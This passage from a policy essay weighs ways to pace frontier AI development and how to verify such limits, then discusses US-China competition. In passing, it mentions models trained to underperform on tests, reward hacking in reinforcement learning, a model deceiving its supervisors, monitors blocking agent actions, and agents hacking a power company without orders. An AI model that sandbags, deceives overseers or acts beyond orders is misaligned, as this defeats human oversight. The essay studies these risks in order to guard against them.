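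Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then be paying for results that its rivals could use. But if companies had to publish too much, they would keep their secret production methods out of safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it if the system worked.

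The full 25 percent would be a large increase. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic used 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety in one week of July. If research and development took half of all its compute, safety received 3 percent of the total, and the proposed minimum would be about eight times as much.

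A fixed share also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. Suppose a developer cuts capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its compute, and its total compute doubles every six months. After about 20 months, it would have as much compute for capability research as before the cut. Westover suggests a fixed amount instead, such as a tenth of what a company was spending at the end of 2026.

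Companies could get around either limit by disguising research as work for a customer. Auditors would need data-centre records and the identities of large customers to detect this. But the auditors would have less room for favouritism than with most other measures, because the same percentages would apply to every company.

### Prediction error

Two weeks before Kaplan's article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Mint, *What is perplexity metric*). In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, before it learns to follow instructions or solve problems. Loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave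 to the piece that actually came next. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) so that companies could begin to compare their progress.

Loss misses what a model learns afterward through reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, with a capability score for each:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
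|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could push developers to rely even more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get high scores by the wrong means when the training tasks are flawed.

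Different companies' figures are also hard to compare, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into pieces. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes one exception, in which Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, divided the same way, and reported 0.819. An outside evaluator could run such a test on every company's models, using text that none of them had seen.

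Kaplan still thinks loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be. A developer could use loss as an early warning during training, then measure the finished model's abilities directly.

### A cap on the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version, explains, it places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so not every model has to take every test. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

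1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. If *D* is 150 and *α* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 gets half the answers right, one at 160 gets 73 percent and one at 174 gets 92 percent. Further improvement would hardly show on that benchmark, so the index constantly needs harder ones.

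The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Suppose it stands at 174 when a law halves that rate:

| | Without a cap | Cap of 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 174 | 174 |
| After one year | 188 | 181 |
| After two years | 202 | 188 |

The cap delays a score of 188 by one year and a score of 202 by two. Without a cap, progress may not stay at 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that the rise became about 90 percent faster in April 2024. If AI research doubled the rate again to 28 points a year, developers would reach 202 in one year without the cap and in four years with it. A fixed cap therefore slows development more when uncapped progress would be faster.

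The law should set one ceiling for all companies instead of limiting each company's increase. A company at 160 could then gain 21 points in the first year while the leader gained 7, so the rule would not protect the leader from competition.

Measurement error is a serious problem. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is as wide as a full year's allowance under the cap. Officials would have to decide whether a company breaks the law when its model's estimated score is above the ceiling or only when the whole range is. They would also have to decide what happens to a model that turns out stronger than expected. The company might have to leave it unused until the ceiling rose.

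A company could also train a model to do badly on tests. Lifland and colleagues think evaluators could often detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by searching the company's records for signs that it taught the model to underperform. They also recommend keeping some benchmarks private. An easier trick would be to improve a model at AI research while neglecting other subjects that count equally toward the average, so setting a separate limit on dangerous skills would be safer than relying on one overall score. Outsiders can test only public models, so evaluators would need inside access to test internal ones.

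### Waiting between generations

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps build the next one. He proposed it because AI cannot yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future," as quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. During the wait, researchers could keep using older models. Under Anthropic's own 14-day version, they may also use the new model for alignment, security and other safety work.

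Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of about nine months. Suppose AI research is fully automated, so that each generation of models builds the next. The number of generations a year would be:

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14 days | 90 days | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 15 days | 24.3 | 12.6 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

The longer waits matter most if AI makes development very fast. Lifland and colleagues point out that people who doubt this will happen therefore lose little by accepting the rule. The public would also probably get each model before its developer used it for AI research, giving society time to react. But the rule limits only how often a new generation can contribute, not how much better it is than the last.

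A company could get around a limit by calling a new model an update of an old one, by training an old model on the new one's outputs and using the old model for research, or by describing capability research as safety work. Techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt from its 14-day rule, and that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule for the pretraining it says it delayed. Anthropic did mention a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. To enforce a binding rule, evaluators would need to see training records and check what each model was used for.

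### How much of the research AI does

A limit could also depend directly on how far AI has taken over AI research. Infobae reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August and contributed to more than 90 percent of it.

These percentages are hard to convert into research speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). At 90 percent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 95 percent 20 times. A small error in the index would therefore matter much more when automation was nearly complete than it does now. Real gains would be smaller if researchers still had to wait for experiments to run.

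METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and found that the pace since October 2025 was about twice that of the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the speed-up is much harder to see in public models alone.

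Companies could easily misreport the share of their research that is automated. A company could have an employee approve each of an AI agent's decisions and count the project as led by a human. Evaluators would have to interview staff and read project records to find out who really chose the experiments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating*, METR's Ajeya Cotra says Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If a law used a phrase that vague, companies and evaluators would argue over whether the threshold had been crossed just when the limit was supposed to apply.

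### A cap on assessed risk

All these quantities are proxies for the danger, which Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to limit directly. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid each company from exceeding a set level of risk.

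As an example, they suggest limiting the chance of catastrophe to an average of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the combined chance would reach about 40 percent after 17 months, compared with 75 percent at full speed, a figure Gan also used. They admit that their limit is enormous compared with the aviation standard of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but think even 1 percent might be hard to achieve.

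A cap on risk rewards any precaution that works, including ones that don't slow development. A company could lower its estimated risk by choosing a less efficient but safer design or by withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its supervisors. It could also move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety.

The main difficulty is estimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no validated method supports such estimates, and that governments should not restrict people based on probabilities they cannot justify. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percent. The average, 1.2 percent, is over the limit, so the company must slow down, even though two of the three assessors think it is well within the limit. Replacing the most pessimistic assessor could reverse the decision,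 so the main political fight would be over who the assessors are.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that companies would pressure assessors and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. They recommend starting with simpler limits. Westover, who also thinks the science is too immature, would start with a six-month wait or a limit on research compute. Either could take effect before anyone had agreed on how to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

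### Evaluators inside the company

Every measure except the abilities of public models requires information from inside the company. Embedded evaluators could collect this information continuously. To enforce a limit on pace, they would need access to training schedules, records of computing use, unreleased models, research logs and staff.

When METR reviewed Anthropic, the company gave it such access, including test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, and let it reach its own conclusions. Anthropic then removed much of the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. Some of the removed findings were among those that most influenced METR's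 conclusions about risk. To avoid this conflict between secrecy and disclosure, evaluators could give the full report to a government agency and publish a shorter one.

American bank supervision offers a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners in the offices of the largest national banks. The examiners have a legal right to see the banks' records, and the agency can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. Banks pay for the supervision through fees to the agency, so an examiner does not depend on the bank for the next contract. The agency also rotates its lead examiners to keep them from growing too close to the people they supervise.

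Examiners can still miss problems or fail to get them fixed. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from examiners, who had also failed to follow up on warning signs. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Access therefore has to come with a duty to report and an agency willing to act.

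AI evaluators have much weaker powers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has signed its agreements with four organisations. Both companies chose to admit the evaluators and negotiated their access, and neither has to stop a training run because an evaluator objects. A law could fix this by protecting evaluators from dismissal and applying the remedies already discussed for auditors. Officials would assign the evaluators, a common fund would pay them, and the government and the company would receive their reports at the same time.

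Evaluators would also need software. According to Infobae, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents, and its monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A handful of people could examine only a sample of the blocked decisions, and they would also have to look for dangerous decisions that the monitors had allowed.

### What delay costs

Limits on pace postpone AI's benefits as well as its dangers, including the cures and economic growth that Amodei expects. If a one-year delay postponed treatments that would save a million lives a year, the deaths in the meantime would be as real a loss as deaths in a disaster.

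Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe and how many people the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill 800 million people, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. If it would kill 10 million, the delay has to cut the chance by more than 10 percentage points. If it would kill fewer than a million, no reduction is large enough. Nobody can yet measure how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk, and forecasts of cures are uncertain too.

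A limit on pace need not sacrifice all the benefits of a year's progress. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could produce years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, as long as companies built more data centres. A rule like the 70 percent minimum for customers would leave developers more computing power to run existing models. But a treatment that only a stronger model could discover would still come later.

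Delay can also reduce safety. Stronger models may be better at alignment research and at defending computer networks, and a bad limit could hold them back even when they are safe. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might implement it badly. They recommend preparing now by giving officials more information about automated research and deciding which levels of automation are dangerous. If a company passed one of those levels, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the AI it already has.

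## Competition between states

A national law binds only developers within that country's reach. If the United States slows its companies and China doesn't, American caution might only change which country builds the most powerful AI first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this objection in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research and compress many years of progress into a short time. A country slightly ahead at that point could develop weapons its rivals could not defend against. If AI made research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner also thought a comfortable lead would give the United States some time to work on safety, so his argument allows a slowdown that does not use up the lead.

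President Trump told reporters in September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks had estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". His plan to pace AI development now includes measures to protect America's lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation of frontier models.

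### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to this estimate, because Epoch AI counts from public release and American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

The gap would probably be wider if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation lets Chinese developers make up about half of that lead, though it had little evidence for this figure. Chinese developers also save money by waiting. Training data that American companies buy at a high price may cost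 a tenth as much a few months later. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist saving effort by riding close behind another.

Other estimates of the American advantage in computing power are lower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates it at nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates it at ten to one, which it equates to a lead of one to two years.

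Because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, a developer can give up a large share of its computing power and lose little time. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving shortens that lead by a little over three months. American developers that cut their research computing by half would keep a lead of about 10 months from computing power alone, before counting what their rivals learn from them. Cutting it to a quarter would leave 6.5 months, and cutting it to a tenth would leave only about two. The AI Futures Project's 5 percent limit on capability research would be a tenfold cut for a company that now uses half its computing power for that research, so the United States could not safely adopt the limit alone for long.

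Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States did not. If the United States had nine times as much computing power as China but split it equally among five companies, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project.

### How long a slowdown the lead would allow

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its developers work at half speed for two years. They make one year's normal progress in that time, which gives safety researchers an extra year. Where this leaves the two countries depends on how much Chinese developers slow down as well:

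| Chinese pace during the two years | Position at the end, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | China 5 months ahead |
| A quarter slower | United States 1 month ahead |
| Half as fast | United States 7 months ahead |

If Trump is right that the lead is at least a year, the United States would at worst end up level in the first case. His estimate therefore supports a slowdown better than Sacks's does.

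Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers would slow down. Existing American models would still help them catch up, but after that they would have nobody to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

Delaying public releases would put the American lead at even less risk. If American developers kept building but held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or grow. mtslive's *America First* similarly argues that coordination among American companies would slow progress on open models elsewhere, but describes this as speculation. Because a release delay would not slow internal development, it protects the lead better than it reduces the risk of losing control.

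### The dispute over distillation

In early September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. The ministry said many AI companies use distillation, and it accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly.

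Companies commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the American complaint is about copying a competitor's model without permission. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that the company bars access from China and from companies anywhere majority-owned by Chinese entities. Grey-market resellers get around such bans. In February, Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges with its models by Chinese companies, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. ChinaTalk puts a later campaign by Alibaba at 151 million exchanges.

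These counts show that the copying is large, but not how much it improved the Chinese models. Anthropic competes with those models and supports export controls, so it has an interest in making distillation look important. The effect of a slowdown depends on how much Chinese developers learn from distillation, whether or not it is legitimate.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. Anthropic has early evidence that this cut the amount of data that distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But a customer who uses a model to write software still sees the code and most of the steps the model takes. A rival can run the code, keep what works and train on it without the hidden reasoning. Coding is the skill most useful for automating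 AI research.

### Whether winning makes a country safer

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race endangers the country that starts it in three ways. First, the country might lose. Second, the race might lead to war, because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals could both expect to win. A government that feared an AI-assisted strike on its nuclear forces might also act hastily in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. Third, the winner might lose control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that American policy could provoke it to do so.

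A lead in AI helps protect a country from its own AI system only if the country uses the extra time to be more careful, as Aschenbrenner wanted. A government that treats every month as precious will find that hard.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should remove safety rules now to win a lasting advantage and deal with the dangers later. He argues that the advantage does not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But a gap in test scores can shrink because the best models are nearing the maximum score, and more recent estimates still put China half a year or more behind.

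Abiri also argues that good rules can help innovation. In a pilot of a US government framework for managing AI risks, 67 percent of participants said the framework streamlined their work. But the framework is voluntary guidance, so this result doesn't show whether a waiting period or a cap on computing power would slow innovation.

Abiri's argument about how governments react to one another is more convincing. American officials cite China when they oppose safety rules, and Abiri cites research describing Chinese rules as "strategically lenient" to avoid holding back Chinese companies. If each government drops a safeguard because the other might, neither gains an advantage, and both face more accidents and better-equipped criminals and hostile groups.

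Companies can add to this pressure by moving work to the country with the weakest rules, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. If one country required a 90-day wait before a new model could help build the next, a developer might do that work in a neighbouring country. Governments that want investment may weaken their rules before any company leaves. The EU AI Act limits this by applying to models sold in Europe wherever developers train them, but a law based on sales does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, outside Europe.

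### What Washington and Beijing would have to believe

The New Indian Express describes a model of a race between two players by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the value of winning, the cost of losing control and how certain they are that the prize exists. Each of the four outcomes fits different beliefs:

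| Outcome | What the states do | Beliefs that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Racing is too dangerous even if the rival pauses |
| Trust | Both prefer to pause but may race out of fear | Pausing together is best, but the rival may cheat |
| Preemption | Both race | Winning is worth the danger |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader fears disaster, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |

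Trust corresponds to the assurance game described earlier, while Preemption fits the prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins implies that winning has the highest possible value, which leaves the least room for an agreement. The assurance game fits only if both governments believe that an out-of-control AI system threatens them about as much as the other's victory does, and each has good reason to expect the other to hold back.

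Amodei's plan assumes that China might race while America slows, so it relies on chip controls to keep China behind. But in the Leuven model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and a shortage of chips does not increase that fear. Chip controls can give America more time to be careful, but they also make China less willing to trust America.

China's official response supports this concern. Asked about Amodei's essay on September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for all parties to work together and said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts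 China's access to computing power.

Chinese leaders have acknowledged that AI poses risks. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent AI security risks. UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026) reports that Xi said humans should keep control of the technology.

The United States and China would struggle to agree on terms even if both feared disaster. If an agreement let each country's best models improve by the same amount each year, the United States would stay ahead indefinitely and China would have little reason to sign. If it instead set the same capability limit for both, China would catch up, which Amodei and the Trump administration want to prevent. Washington could offer to relax some chip controls in exchange for inspections.

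### Chip controls and clubs

Chhabra called chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. American rules allow some sales, but under conditions published in January in the Federal Register (2026), licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to build their own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

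Chinese developers also rent American chips abroad. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a rule announced on November 16 that targets data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if a data centre will give Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule should slow Chinese developers if officials enforce it, but it also gives China another reason to make its own chips, which the United States could not control.

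A club of countries could use access to chips to spread safety standards. Members would adopt the same rules for frontier developers and sell advanced chips only to countries that also adopted them. William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for climate policy in 2015, with tariffs on countries that stayed out. The second step of Amodei's plan, coordination among companies in democratic countries, could be a start. But the American government would have to want common standards, and Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, so there could be two clubs with different standards.

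*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a harsher method, in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving it.

### The hotline

On September 25, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House did not specify who would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents it would cover.

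In November, Bessent said the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Later that month, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

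A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow its AI development, and either can stop answering. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

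### What one country can check in another

Arms control treaties have often restricted activities that other countries could observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express applies the same reasoning to AI, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

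| What a treaty might limit | Can another country check it today? |
|---|---|
| Abilities of released models | Yes, by testing them |
| Number of large data centres | Mostly, from satellite images and power use |
| Number of advanced chips | Partly, from sales records, though smuggling hides some |
| Computing power used to train one model | Only with access to the developer's records or chips |
| Speed of recursive self-improvement | No, and even inspectors have no agreed measure |

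Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models' weights, so American researchers can examine those models closely. Data-centre records may also improve, since Malaysia's trade minister said in November that operators there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Verifying anything further requires inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both sides could check compliance without learning everything about how the factories worked. Inspecting AI development is harder, because the records that reveal a forbidden training run may also reveal how to train a better model.

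*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check whether countries are keeping to limits on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would later describe how it had trained the model, and inspectors would check whether the saved records matched that description, ideally on equipment both sides trusted. Inspectors would also have to know where nearly all the advanced chips were, so a country with a secret data centre could still cheat. The system would work much better for a limit on computing power than for a limit on self-improvement.

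### What would change each side's view

The companies' new defences against distillation could show how much Chinese developers depend on American models. If they depend on them as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, the gap should grow from about seven months toward 13 as the defences take effect. People who oppose a slowdown because of China would then have less reason to fear one. If the gap stays at seven months even though the defences work, supporters of a slowdown should accept that Chinese developers can advance without much help, and that America could slow down on its own for much less time without losing its lead. A large supply of advanced Chinese chips would support the same conclusion.

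American officials might also change their minds if China let foreign inspectors into a large data centre, or if an American model caused a disaster that a longer lead over China could not have prevented. Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe that pacing is about safety if the United States accepted the same inspections of its own data centres and offered terms that did not keep China permanently behind. A serious accident with a Chinese model could also make them fear the race more, especially if they used the hotline to report it and the United States helped instead of exploiting the news.
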